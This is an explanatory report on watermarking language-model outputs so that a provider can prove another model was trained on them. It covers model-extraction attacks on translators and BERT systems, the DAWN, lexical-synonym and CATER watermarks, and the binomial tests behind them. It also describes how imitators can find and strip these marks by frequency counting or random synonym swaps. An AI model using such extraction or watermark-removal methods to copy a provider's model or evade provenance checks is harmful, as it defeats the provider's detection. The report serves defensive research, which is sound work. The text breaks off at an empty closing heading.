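# Watermarking the text and code a model produces to show that another model was trained on them

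## Imitation training and the case for marking a model's answers

A language model is a program that writes text or code by choosing one small piece after another. The companies that build the largest models mostly sell access to them rather than the models themselves. A customer sends a query over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay on the company's machines. Even without the weights, anyone who collects enough answers can train a second model to answer in much the same way.

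Output watermarking is a way to detect imitation training. The provider (the company or person whose model answers the queries) puts a hidden statistical bias into its answers, for instance by swapping certain words for synonyms according to a secret rule. A model trained on those answers should pick up the bias. The provider can then query a suspect model and run a statistical test for the bias in its answers.

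### How imitation training works

Imitation training means training one model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Security researchers call it model extraction, and AI companies usually call it distillation. The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the one that learns from them is called the student.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current procedure for imitation training. The imitator starts with an existing base model, S₀, and a list of queries, x₁ to x_N. It sends each query to the teacher, T, and records the answer, yᵢ = T(xᵢ). It then fine-tunes S₀ on the N pairs, which means continuing the model's training on this smaller, chosen set of examples until it tends to produce something like yᵢ when given xᵢ. The result is the student, S. The imitator doesn't need to know how the teacher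 works inside, and standard fine-tuning tools are enough, as *DistillGuard* (2026) points out.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation widely used and legitimate, since laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is over training on someone else's model without permission, which Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry rejects such charges from the US and calls distillation common practice, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

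Copying a model by querying it predates chatbots. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the first formal treatment to Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 copied simple models such as decision trees through their public query interfaces. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied a question-answering system built on BERT, a publicly released language model, using Wikipedia paragraphs and "questions" made of words drawn at random from each paragraph. The copy scored 86.1 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, against 90.6 for the original. The researchers estimated that the queries cost about $115.

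### The imitation of commercial translators

*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) gave the clearest early demonstration of imitation training against real products. Wallace, Stern and Song first tested it in the laboratory, using their own German-to-English translator as the teacher. The teacher scored 34.6 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. A student with the same design and the same source sentences scored 34.4. A student with a different design, trained on sentences from a different kind of text, scored 33.8 but needed three times as much data.

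They then turned to Google, Bing and Systran. For English to German, they sent each service about 4.5 million sentences and trained a student on the translations it returned. They tested the students on news, which resembled the queries, and on TED talk transcripts, which did not.

| Service | News: original | News: student | TED talks: original | TED talks: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
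| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

For Nepali to English, a pair with far less training text available, Google scored 22.1, the student 22.0, and the best public system 15.1. Imitation therefore produced a better model for this pair than any that could have been downloaded.

Imitation was also cheap. At official prices, running the English sentences through Google's paid interface would have cost $12,803, and running them through Bing's would have cost $6,000. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an imitator could instead scrape a free online demo for around $10, at five seconds a sentence on the cheapest rented machines. These figures exclude the cost of training the student.

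Wallace and colleagues also used BLEU to measure how closely the student's translations matched the teacher's in wording, which matters more for watermarking than the headline scores. Two translators trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other, while the closest student scored 69.7 against its teacher. Imitation training had therefore carried over habits of phrasing as well as competence, and a watermark in the choice of words is such a habit. The closeness varies with the task, however. Krishna and colleagues' question-answering student scored only 59.2 F1 against its teacher on new nonsense questions of the kind it had trained on.

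### Why mark the answers

Providers would rather prevent imitation than prove it afterwards, but prevention is hard. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that an imitator's queries look plausible one by one, so a provider can become suspicious only after many requests. A filter for unusual queries also catches honest customers with unusual needs. Wallace and colleagues tried a subtler defence, a system that generated 100 alternative translations of a sentence and returned the one most likely to push an imitator's training in the wrong direction. At one setting, this lowered the imitation model's score only from 34.5 to 32.7, while also lowering the provider's own score from 34.6 to 33.8 and requiring considerable extra computation.

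To prove copying after the fact, a model's owner needs a mark, and older methods put it in the model itself. *ZKROWNN* (2023) describes marks embedded in a network's weights or in its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it processes an input. Such a mark is useful against someone who steals the model file, because the file contains the mark. In imitation training, the imitator doesn't take the file but trains a student with its own weights. *CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that the provider has no access to the student's parameters and controls only the responses it sends out.

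Another established way to mark a model is for its owner to train it to give wrong answers to a set of odd inputs. This fails for much the same reason. If an imitator never sends those inputs, the wrong answers won't be in its training data, and the student model can't learn them.

### Deliberately wrong answers

The first attempts to mark a model's responses moved this trick to the query interface. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that sits in front of an image classifier and falsifies fewer than 0.5% of its answers. A keyed hash, a scrambling function that only the holder of a secret key can reproduce, turns each image into a number. If the number falls below a set limit, the system shuffles the classifier's most probable labels and returns a wrong one. The same image gets the same answer whichever customer sends it, so imitators cannot find the falsified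 answers by comparing the ones they received. The provider records the wrong answers each customer received. To test a suspect model, the provider sends it those images and counts how often it repeats the mistakes.

The number of falsified answers a model repeats can be very persuasive evidence. An unrelated classifier with 256 possible labels has little chance of giving the same wrong label even once. Szyller and colleagues calculated that 27 falsified answers would be enough to identify a student of such a model, even if the student repeated only somewhat more than half of them. With ten labels, the number rises to 109. In six extraction experiments, the students reproduced between 71% and 100% of the falsified answers.

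Krishna and colleagues tested the same idea on language tasks, giving wrong answers to 0.1% of queries. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, a student repeated 52.8% of the planted answers after three passes over its training data and 87.2% after ten. A student trained on unaltered answers gave the planted responses only 2.8% of the time. In question answering, the student reproduced only 5.7% of the planted answers exactly after three passes, and 74.7% after ten. A student trained only briefly may therefore retain little of the watermark.

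*Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes two drawbacks of the method in arguing for a different approach. The provider cannot tell imitators from customers, so it must store everyone's altered queries. It must then replay them to each suspect model, which is expensive if that model charges for access. The storage complaint looks overstated for image classifiers, since Szyller and colleagues estimated that a million customers would require a few terabytes at most. Replay is the heavier burden. They estimated that checking the marks of 100,000 customers would take seven hours on one graphics processor, but that means 2.7 million queries, and they assumed that a trusted judge could send them to the suspect model for free.

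Honest users also receive the errors. A wrong label on one image in several hundred may be tolerable, but a paying customer who gets a false translation or broken code has a real grievance, even if this rarely happens. Because the evidence consists of particular queries, an imitator can also prepare for them. Krishna and colleagues point out that it could return random answers to any query that exactly matches one in its training data.

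### What an output watermark must do

With a statistical bias, the provider doesn't need the stored list. If a secret rule favours one of two equally good words wherever they occur, almost any long answer contains some evidence, so the provider can test a suspect model with questions that nobody has asked before.

A mark in a model's answers has to be harmless, because every customer receives it, and hard to notice, because an imitator who finds the rule behind it can undo it. A 2021 paper by He and colleagues starts from these two requirements. A student model must also be able to learn the mark. It can learn a wrong answer because the error stands out so sharply, but it learns a mild preference between two words only through repetition, so those words have to appear often in ordinary answers.

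The provider must be able to run the test from outside. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual position, called black-box access, in which the tester can choose prompts and read the replies but can't see the suspect model's weights or training data. Finally, the test must rarely implicate an innocent developer. These requirements conflict, because a stronger bias is easier to learn and to test for, but also easier to notice.

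### The null hypothesis, the p-value and the false positive

How rare false accusations will be is a statistical question, which coin tosses can illustrate. Suppose a gambler suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it 20 times and gets 16 heads. The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation, that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. A fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 20 tosses about 0.6% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.006.

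The 0.6% is the chance that a fair coin would show 16 or more heads in 20 tosses, not the chance that this coin is fair. The chance that it is fair also depends on how common loaded coins are, which the tosses don't measure. The p-value does control the rate of false positives, which here are fair coins that the gambler calls loaded. If the gambler tosses 1,000 fair coins 20 times each and calls every coin with 16 or more heads loaded, there will be about six false positives.

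A stricter threshold reduces the number of false positives. To keep them below 0.1%, a rate at which Chang and colleagues report their results, the gambler would have to require at least 18 heads in 20 tosses. But a coin that lands heads four times in five reaches 18 in only about 20% of such runs, so the test would usually miss it. With more tosses, the gambler could detect such a coin more often while keeping false positives below 0.1%.

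In a watermark test, each toss is a place in the suspect model's text where either of two forms would do, and heads is the form that the secret rule favours. The null hypothesis is that the suspect has no connection with the watermark. A model with no such connection may still write "big" more often than "large", and the test has to allow for that. It also has to allow for repeated attempts. Szyller and colleagues used a separate mark for each of a million customers, so they divided the permitted error rate for each test by a million.

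### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The word "watermark" comes up in several different investigations. A teacher with a suspicious essay wants to know whether a certain model wrote it. An author may want to know whether a developer used a certain book or dataset for training, which researchers call membership inference when the question concerns single examples. This report is about whether a developer trained a model on the answers of a provider's model. The provider can test this without finding its own text anywhere, by checking the suspect model's answers to new questions for a pattern that the model could hardly have learned elsewhere.

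Investigators can test for this without a watermark. In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) use a hypothesis test to decide whether a model was distilled or trained independently. They train comparison models of both kinds, measure how well each predicts the teacher's reasoning, and compare the suspect's score with theirs. In a small trial with one pair of model families, the test identified every distilled model at a 2% significance level. Rawat and colleagues tried to identify a student's teacher from four candidates. Using the probability the student assigned to each candidate's answers, they were right 28.6% of the time for one teacher and never for the other two, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. When they compared the student with an earlier version of the same model, they identified the teacher every time.

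That success depends on having a suitable earlier version of the suspect and the probabilities behind its words, and a provider often lacks these. A watermark can be detected from the words alone, but the provider has to mark its answers before sending them out, because unmarked answers will leave no mark in a student. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic has watermarked the text of the Claude models that it has released since August 2026.

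## Synonym and spelling substitution, 2011 to 2022

*Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues at Google, 2011) introduced an early statistical watermark for machine translations. Translation systems at the time learned partly from pairs of web pages with the same content in two languages. Some of those pages were machine translations, so a system trained on them could learn its own old mistakes. The watermark was meant to help the researchers recognise their system's translations on the web and leave them out of the next round of training.

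To see how common such pages were, they searched the source code of their collected pages for translation plug-ins. In page pairs that included English, plug-ins had produced 50.6% of the material for Tagalog, 44.5% for Hindi and 41.9% for Galician. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, found that machine translations still make up a large fraction of all web text in languages with little material online.

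### Choosing translations by their hash

A statistical translation system ranks many candidate translations of a sentence, and the best few are often about equally good. Venugopal and colleagues generated 100 candidates for each sentence and used a secret hash to turn each candidate into a string of ones and zeros. These bits look random, but the same text always gives the same bits. In the simplest version, the system returns the candidate with the highest share of ones. If three good candidates had hashes with three, four and six ones out of eight, the user would get the candidate with six.

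To check a document, the provider hashes each sentence and counts the ones in the resulting bits. In unmarked text each bit is equally likely to be a one or a zero, so the p-value is the chance of getting at least that many heads in the same number of fair coin tosses.

Hashing a whole sentence means that changing one word scrambles all of its bits, so Venugopal and colleagues tried hashing short runs of words instead. A 20-word sentence contains 51 runs of three, four or five words, and each word belongs to at most 12 of them, so most of the bits survive a small edit.

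Single words would survive editing even better, but when Venugopal and colleagues hashed them, the test wrongly flagged far more unmarked French documents than the chosen threshold allowed. A few words account for much of any text, and every occurrence of a word gives the same bits. If the hash of a very common word happens to contain mostly ones, almost any document will seem to carry the mark. Runs of three to five words and whole sentences gave error rates close to the expected ones, so the researchers kept those two versions.

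To limit the harm to the translations, the system also weighed each candidate's contribution to the mark against its estimated loss of quality. The researchers accepted a loss of 0.2 BLEU. At that level, hashing whole sentences let them recognise 85% of marked French text and over 90% of marked text in Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. When they hashed runs of three to five words instead, the French figure fell to 77%. With a threshold of 5%, the test wrongly identified between 1.8% and 7.5% of unmarked text as marked, depending on the language and the version.

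Such error rates are tolerable for a filter, because with each false positive the provider loses only a page of usable training text. They would be far too high to justify accusing a company of copying.

Even as a filter, the idea seems not to have worked well for Google. Peter Norvig, then its director of research, told a conference in 2014 that the company had tried to fingerprint translations through choices of words and syntax but had retired the scheme because it wasn't effective, according to The Register's *Google admits 'garbage in, garbage out' translation problem* (2014). The article doesn't name the 2011 method, though the description fits it.

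Simard (2014), in *Clean Data for Training Statistical MT*, measured how much harm the unwanted translations did. Simard trained translation systems on human translations, then added as much as eight times that amount of text, some or all of it machine-translated. When 5% of the added text was machine-translated, the harm was barely noticeable. When all of it was, a strong system got worse, but a system that started out weaker than the machine translator improved. On medical documents, systems of different starting quality ended up with almost the same score, very close to the machine translator's. Simard concluded that these systems had come to mimic the machine translator, which an imitator would do deliberately.

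### Replacing adjectives by a secret rule

Venugopal and colleagues looked for their mark only in the translations themselves. A provider that wants to catch an imitator needs a mark that a model trained on its text will reproduce in new sentences. Xuanli He and colleagues designed their lexical watermark for this purpose. They published it online in December 2021 and at the AAAI conference in 2022. In their method, the provider's model writes an answer as usual, and the provider changes certain words before sending it.

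The synonym version works on adjectives. He and colleagues also considered nouns and verbs, but these change form with number and tense, so swapping them produced too many errors. The provider prepares the rule as follows:

1. It labels the parts of speech in its training text and ranks the adjectives from the most to the least frequent.
2. Starting at the top, it looks up each adjective in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and takes the last M synonyms listed, which are the least used. It skips any adjective with fewer than M synonyms.
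3. It stops when it has enough adjectives. Each one, together with its M substitutes, forms a synonym set of M + 1 words.
4. It applies a secret hash to each set to get a whole number, I, and divides I by M + 1. The remainder gives the position of the marked word in the set.

Suppose M is 1 and the set contains "great" in position 0 and "outstanding" in position 1. If the hash gives an odd number, the remainder is 1, and the provider writes "outstanding" wherever its model would have written "great". If the number is even, "great" is the marked word and stays in the text. The marked word is therefore the ordinary one in some sets and the rare one in others, but it never changes within a set. If the adjective is common enough, the same preference appears thousands of times in the student's training data.

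The spelling version uses words that British and American writers spell differently. The hash picks one spelling for each word, so a marked service might always write "colour" and "center". Human writers normally keep to one system, so the mixture reveals a student model. M is always 1 here because each word has only two spellings.

Every customer receives the same substitutions. The provider only has to keep the synonym sets and the hash, and it can change both from time to time.

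### The hit ratio and the binomial test

To test a suspect model, the provider sends it queries and searches the answers for words from the synonym sets. The hit ratio is k/n, where n is the number of such words and k is the number that are the marked member of their set. He and colleagues treat a model as suspicious if its hit ratio exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, and then calculate a p-value to measure the strength of the evidence.

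Under the null hypothesis, the suspect model uses each of the M + 1 words in a set equally often, so the chance of a marked word at any one place is p = 1/(M + 1). In ordinary English, writers use "great" far more often than "outstanding". The hash spreads the marks across common and rare words, and the formula relies on the common and rare marked words balancing out.

If each place is also independent of the others, k follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in n tosses of a coin. The probability of exactly i marked words is C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of n. He and colleagues add up these probabilities in both directions:

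- β₁ is the probability of k or more marked words, the sum from i = k to i = n.
- β₂ is the probability of k or fewer, the sum from i = 0 to i = k.
- The p-value is twice the smaller of β₁ and β₂.

For example, suppose a provider uses M = 1 and finds 40 places with a choice in the suspect's answers, 33 of them with the marked word. The hit ratio is 33/40, or 0.825. A model without a preference would produce about 20 marked words. With two equally likely words at each of 40 places, there are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible patterns of choices, and about 23.2 million of them contain 33 or more marked words. β₁ is the fraction of patterns that do, 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the p-value is twice that, 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 24,000.

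Doubling the smaller probability makes the test two-sided, so too few marked words count as evidence as well as too many. A model that wrote the marked word in only 7 of the 40 places would get the same p-value, although it plainly hadn't learned to prefer the marked words. The provider therefore has to look at the hit ratio first.

### How well the students learned the mark

He and colleagues tried the method on German-to-English translation (about 4.5 million training examples), summaries of news articles (about 287,000) and captions for photographs (about 567,000). Teacher and student had the same design and used the same source material, and in the main experiments the student learned only from the teacher's marked answers. These conditions favour a watermark. The researchers tested each student on only 200 items.

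For comparison, they also trained students on text marked by the 2011 method, hashing single words, pairs, triples or whole sentences. Each cell in the table gives the hit ratio, the p-value and the loss of quality compared with a student trained on unmarked answers. For the 2011 method, the hit ratio is the share of bits that are ones. Quality is BLEU for translation, ROUGE-L (another measure of overlap with a human text) for summaries, and SPICE (which compares the objects and relations described) for captions. Students trained on unmarked answers scored 30.3 for translation, 35.0 for summaries and 19.5 for captions.

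| Mark | Translation | Summaries | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 method, single words | 0.65; < 10⁻⁴; 0.7 | 0.63; < 10⁻⁴; 0.9 | 0.61; < 10⁻³; 0.3 |
| 2011 method, word pairs | 0.64; < 10⁻⁴; 0.5 | 0.54; > 0.1; 0.7 | 0.58; < 10⁻²; 0.1 |
| 2011 method, word triples | 0.54; > 0.1; 0.3 | 0.53; > 0.1; 0.1 | 0.53; > 0.1; 0.1 |
| 2011 method, whole sentences | 0.54; > 0.1; 0.1 | 0.55; > 0.1; 1.0 | 0.54; > 0.1; 0.0 |
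| Spelling | 1.00; < 10⁻⁴; 0.5 | 1.00; < 10⁻⁴; 0.2 | 1.00; < 10⁻³; 0.0 |
| Synonyms, M = 1 | 0.87; < 10⁻⁴; 0.1 | 0.81; < 10⁻⁹ (printed as >); 0.8 | 1.00; < 10⁻¹²; 0.1 |
| Synonyms, M = 2 | 0.92; < 10⁻⁸; 0.2 | 0.91; < 10⁻¹²; 0.4 | 1.00; < 10⁻¹⁴; 0.2 |

The published table gives the p-value for summaries with one synonym as "> 10⁻⁹", which must be a misprint for "< 10⁻⁹". Almost any model that was not trained on the marked text has a p-value above 10⁻⁹, so the printed entry would not be evidence of copying. The corrected entry fits the hit ratio of 0.81 and the statement by He and colleagues that their marks consistently beat the unmarked students on all three tasks.

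The marked students used the marked spelling every time and the marked synonym in at least four out of five places. Unmarked students had hit ratios close to 1/(M + 1) and p-values above 0.1, so the test did not flag them on these 200 items.

The spelling mark has a perfect hit ratio but modest p-values because the p-value also depends on the number of choices. If every choice is a hit, the p-value is 2 × 0.5ⁿ for n choices, which falls below 10⁻⁴ at 15 choices and below 10⁻⁵ at 18. If He and colleagues rounded to the nearest power of ten, their 200 translated sentences contained only 15 to 17 words with two spellings. By the same calculation, the synonym mark with M = 1 had about 30 choices. Text of this kind offers few choices, so a provider would need a lot of it.

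In *CATER*, He and colleagues repeated the translation test with 3,003 sentences. The p-value fell below 10⁻¹³ for spelling and below 10⁻¹⁰ for synonyms, while the 2011 method with single words reached only 10⁻². This evidence is stronger than before, but with fifteen times as much text, the p-values should have been far smaller if the students were as consistent as the first test suggested. Either the reported limits are far above the actual p-values or the hit ratios were lower on the larger sample.

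The differences in quality are too small and irregular to rank the methods. Summary scores fell by 0.8 with one synonym but only 0.4 with two, and the 2011 method lowered them by 1.0 when it hashed whole sentences but by 0.1 when it hashed triples. Chance variation between training runs could easily produce such gaps. The table also scores only the students' output, so it doesn't show the quality of the teacher's altered answers, which are what an honest customer receives.

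In the comparison with the 2011 method, a student model picked up the bias when the hash covered single words, sometimes when it covered pairs, and not detectably when it covered triples or sentences. He et al. think the longer patterns are too hard to imitate. This makes sense because a hash gives unrelated bits to similar phrases, so a student can't work out which new phrases are favoured from those it has seen. It would have to see each phrase often, and most three-word phrases are rare.

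The 2011 method was poorly suited to detecting imitators. Venugopal and colleagues had rejected single words because they produced too many false positives, and a student model doesn't learn the versions they kept. With synonym sets, He and colleagues could use single words, which a student model learns easily, and count only the places where the writer had a choice of words.

### Less favourable conditions

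He and colleagues then relaxed some of their assumptions, using two synonyms per adjective in the remaining experiments. An imitator today would start from a pretrained model, which might keep its existing adjective preferences, so they fine-tuned mBART for translation and BART for summaries on marked answers. Fine-tuning was enough to override those preferences, with p-values below 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹² respectively. Translation quality stayed at 40.4 BLEU, and the summaries lost 0.3 ROUGE-L.

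An imitator also won't know what text the provider trained on. In another test, the teacher had learned from the usual translation data, but the imitator sent it different text, either 250,000 sentences from the IWSLT14 collection or 2.1 million from legal documents. The students' hit ratios were 0.89 and 0.90, compared with 0.92 when the imitator sent the kind of text the teacher was trained on, and both p-values were below 10⁻⁹. The mark still works across different kinds of text because it depends on common adjectives, which appear in most writing.

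In their hardest test, He and colleagues diluted the marked text. An imitator may own some human translations and buy only the rest, so they replaced a random share of the human translations in the student's training set with marked ones. The synonym mark was still detectable when the marked share was 10%, or about 450,000 sentences, while the 2011 method with single words needed more than 20%. He and colleagues plot the p-values for these mixtures but not the hit ratios, so it is hard to judge how strongly the student preferred the marked synonyms at 10%.

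At 5%, the student scored a fraction of a BLEU point higher than one trained on human translations alone. He and colleagues suggest that a little noise in the training data helped, but chance would explain the gain equally well.

### Why more synonyms give a smaller p-value

In the table above, the p-values are smaller with two synonyms than with one. He et al. found that, on the translation task, the p-value kept falling as they raised the number of synonyms, M, to 4, which is about the average for their adjectives. They conclude that larger sets give the provider more confidence in its claim. But most of the fall would happen even if the student had learned nothing more.

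The reason is that a model without a preference picks the marked word half the time when M = 1, but only a fifth of the time when M = 4, because it then has five words to choose from. The same answers from a student therefore look far more unusual when M = 4. The following table shows the earlier example of 33 marked words in 40 places with different values of M. The last column gives the p-values that He and colleagues reported for their translation students.

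| M | Marked words expected in 40 places | p-value for 33 marked words | Reported for translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | < 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 13.3 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | < 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10 | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | < 10⁻¹² |
| 4 | 8 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | < 10⁻¹⁵ |

The two columns of p-values fall at much the same pace, although the hit ratio in the worked example stays at 0.825. In the translation experiments, the hit ratio rose from 0.87 to 0.92 as M went from 1 to 2, so a small part of the improvement may be real. A higher hit ratio can't explain the result for captions, because students wrote the marked word every time with either setting, and the p-value still dropped from below 10⁻¹² to below 10⁻¹⁴. By the formula, the first result needs at least 41 places and the second only 30.

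The smaller p-value is valid if a model that wasn't trained on the marked text would choose each word in the set equally often. One marked word out of five is then less likely to be chosen by chance than one out of two. But the extra strength depends entirely on that assumption, which becomes less believable as the sets grow, because few writers use five synonyms for "great" equally often. Comparing a student's hit ratio with that of an unmarked student better shows how much of the mark it has learned.

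### "A outstanding deal"

Word substitution can make the student model's writing worse. In one example from He and colleagues, a news article about competitiveness mentions "a great deal of individual variability". The student trained on unmarked answers copied the phrase into its summary, while the student trained on marked answers wrote "a outstanding deal of individual variability".

The rule changed "a great deal" to "a outstanding deal", which is wrong in two ways. WordNet lists "outstanding" as a synonym of "great" in the sense of "important", but in this fixed phrase "great" refers to quantity. The provider also failed to change "a" to "an". A competent language model would hardly write "a outstanding" unprompted, so the student must have learned the mistake from its teacher. The mistake therefore helps detection, but every paying customer who asked for a summary could have received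 it too.

The translation example is grammatical but has a similar fault. The German sentence describes the large post-war plan to unite Europe, which has stalled. The unmarked student translates this as "the great post-war plan", which keeps the sense of size. The marked student translates it as "the outstanding post-war plan", which praises the plan but could also mean that it is unfinished.

Automatic scores barely reflect such errors. BLEU and ROUGE-L count matching words and phrases, so replacing "great" with "outstanding" lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the new word fits the sentence. The substitutions are also rare. If 200 sentences contain about 30 places with a choice, most sentences are unchanged, and the average hardly moves even if many of the substitutions are bad. A loss of 0.1 BLEU is therefore weak evidence of whether a customer would notice the watermark.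 Human readers could settle the question by judging only the altered sentences.

*Safeguarding text generation API's intellectual property through meaning-preserving lexical watermarks* (Zhu, Li, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the word lists behind earlier marks didn't account for words with several meanings, which lowered the quality of the text and made the mark easy to find by studying the errors. An imitator can also find the mark by counting words. If it replaces "great" with "outstanding", for example, "great" disappears and "outstanding" becomes unusually common. *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking* (Zhao, Wang and Li, 2023) calls such marks surface-level because an imitator can cancel them by swapping synonyms at random.

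Before imitation training, Topkara and colleagues hid messages in existing texts by swapping words for WordNet synonyms. Choosing synonyms without regard to the sentence can damage its meaning, as Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models*. They also describe methods that use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence. In one of these, Yang and colleagues assign every word a random bit and replace words that have a zero with suitable synonyms that have a one. The detector then looks for a surplus of ones, as Venugopal and colleagues did in 2011.

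## Making the substitutions harder to spot, from 2022

He and colleagues tested their own synonym mark to see how easily an imitator could find it by counting words. They published the result at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, together with a new method called CATER.

They took the position of an imitator who has the provider's marked translations but not its training data. They used five million random sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a sample of ordinary English. They listed the 100 most common words in each collection and divided each word's share of the ordinary text by its share of the marked text. The words with the highest ratios were "different", "new", "great", "high" and "good", which the rule had almost wiped out. Those with the lowest were "novel", "eminent", "dissimilar" and "estimable", a rare word in ordinary writing that had become one of the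 100 most common in the translations.

An imitator who notices this can change the odd words back before training. The spelling mark is even easier to remove, because the imitator only has to convert everything to British or American spelling.

### Letting the grammar decide

CATER also uses synonym sets, but the provider chooses each synonym according to the grammar around it. The simplest version, called first-order, uses the part of speech of the preceding word. The second-order version adds the part of speech of the following word, and the third-order version also adds that of the word two places back. He and colleagues also tried a variant based on the word's grammatical role, such as whether it is the subject of the sentence.

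Suppose a model uses "region" and "area" equally often. Half the time the word follows a pronoun, as in "our region", and half the time it follows an article, as in "the region". The provider now forces "area" after pronouns and "region" after articles:

| Preceding word | Share of cases | Before marking | After marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 50% | 50% "region", 50% "area" | 100% "area" |
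| Article | 50% | 50% "region", 50% "area" | 100% "region" |
| All cases | 100% | 50% "region", 50% "area" | 50% "region", 50% "area" |

An imitator who only counts the two words will find nothing unusual, but a student model can learn to write "our area" and "the region", and the provider can test for that pattern.

To find such rules automatically, the provider looks for the assignment of words to contexts that makes this quantity as small as possible:

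D(P̂(w), P(w)) − (α/|C|) × Σ D(P̂(w|c), P(w|c))

P(w) is the ordinary share of word w within its synonym set, and P(w|c) is its share in context c. Hats denote the same shares after marking. The sum runs over all |C| contexts, and D is a distance, here the sum of squared differences. The first term penalises changes in the overall frequencies, while the second rewards changes within each context. The weight α, which He and colleagues set to 0.01, balances the two terms.

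In the example, the overall shares don't change, so the first term is 0. Within each context, the shares move from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) or (0, 1), a squared distance of 0.5. The total is therefore 0 − 0.01/2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = −0.005. If the provider wrote "area" everywhere, the second term would be the same but the first would rise to 0.5, for a total of 0.495, which is clearly worse than the mixed rule's total.

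Real synonyms are rarely so balanced. If the model wrote "region" 80% of the time, a provider with two equally common contexts could make its overall share only 0%, 50% or 100%. The closest, 100%, would make "area" disappear and bring back the original flaw. With five equally common contexts, the provider could force "area" in one and "region" in the other four, matching the 80% exactly. The method therefore needs many contexts and well-chosen words. He and colleagues started from the 200 most frequent words in the training text, kept the 50 synonym pairs that were closest in meaning, and used only the ten whose overall frequencies changed least.

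When they repeated the comparison with Common Crawl, the marked words no longer stood out. The most extreme words were now ones like "weather", "wind", "Union" and "proposal", which probably reflect what the two collections are about. The second term of the formula has a small weight, but without it the test couldn't tell marked students from unmarked ones.

### What an imitator can learn by counting

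He and colleagues also considered a much better-informed imitator, who knows how CATER works, which synonym sets it uses and what kinds of context it depends on. The imitator lacks only the list of which word goes with which context. The obvious way to recover that list is to look for contexts where one synonym always appears, but in rare contexts this often happens by chance. He and colleagues give two theorems on how well these coincidences hide the real rules.

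One theorem gives a minimum for the number of contexts that the imitator has rarely seen. Suppose there are F grammatical tags and each context uses K of them, giving Fᴷ possible contexts, and the imitator has collected N words from the synonym sets. If Fᴷ is larger than N, the imitator has seen at least Fᴷ − N/(m + 1) contexts no more than m times. This is because every other context must have appeared at least m + 1 times, and N words are enough for at most N/(m + 1) such contexts. With 36 tags and third-order contexts (K = 3), there are 36³ = 46,656 contexts. An imitator with 20,000 relevant words has seen at least 46,656 − 20,000/2 = 36,656 of them no more than once.

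The other theorem concerns how often a rare context looks suspicious because the same word has filled it every time. If a context has appeared m times, the chance of this is the sum of P(w|c)ᵐ over the words in the set, which can only fall as m grows. A context seen once always looks like a rule, because the chance is 100% after one appearance. For two equally common words, it falls to 50% after two appearances and 0.2% after ten.

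The figure of 36,656 is inflated by contexts that the imitator has never seen, which can't mislead it. By the same formula, at least 26,656 of the contexts are empty in this way. In the most extreme case, 10,000 contexts would have two words each and the rest none. If the synonyms were equally common, about half of those 10,000 would still look one-sided by chance, leaving the imitator with some 5,000 false leads.

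A more serious limitation is that the guarantee holds only when there are more contexts than marked words. First-order CATER, which He and colleagues used in most of their experiments, has only 36 contexts, so the theorem offers it no protection. Third-order CATER has 46,656, which may not be enough either. The researchers put the density of marked words at about four per thousand. At 20 words a sentence, the 4.5 million translations in their main experiment would contain around 360,000 marked words. If we apply the theorem to each of the ten synonym pairs separately, with about 36,000 marked words each, it only just holds.

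The theorems also treat every context equally, although a few common ones account for much of any text. An imitator might see "area" or "region" after an article thousands of times, and could compare how often each word appears there with how often each follows an article in Common Crawl. This is the same frequency analysis that defeated the earlier method, applied one context at a time. It should work best on the contexts that give the provider most of its evidence. He and colleagues didn't test this attack. They counted the one-sided contexts for the 200 most common words and found vastly more of them than actual rules, which makes the full list of rules hard to recover, but not necessarily the most useful ones.

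An imitator may not need the list, since both theorems cover inspecting the text but not rewriting it. Zhao and colleagues replaced words at random with synonyms from 50 common sets. They then ranked 20 students and 30 unrelated models by hit ratio and scored the ranking from 0 to 100, where 100 means that every student ranked above every unrelated model. A random order would score about 44. CATER scored between 63 and 69 on three tasks, and the older synonym method scored between 59 and 64. The swaps lowered the imitator's translation score by about one BLEU point.

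### How well students learn the conditional mark

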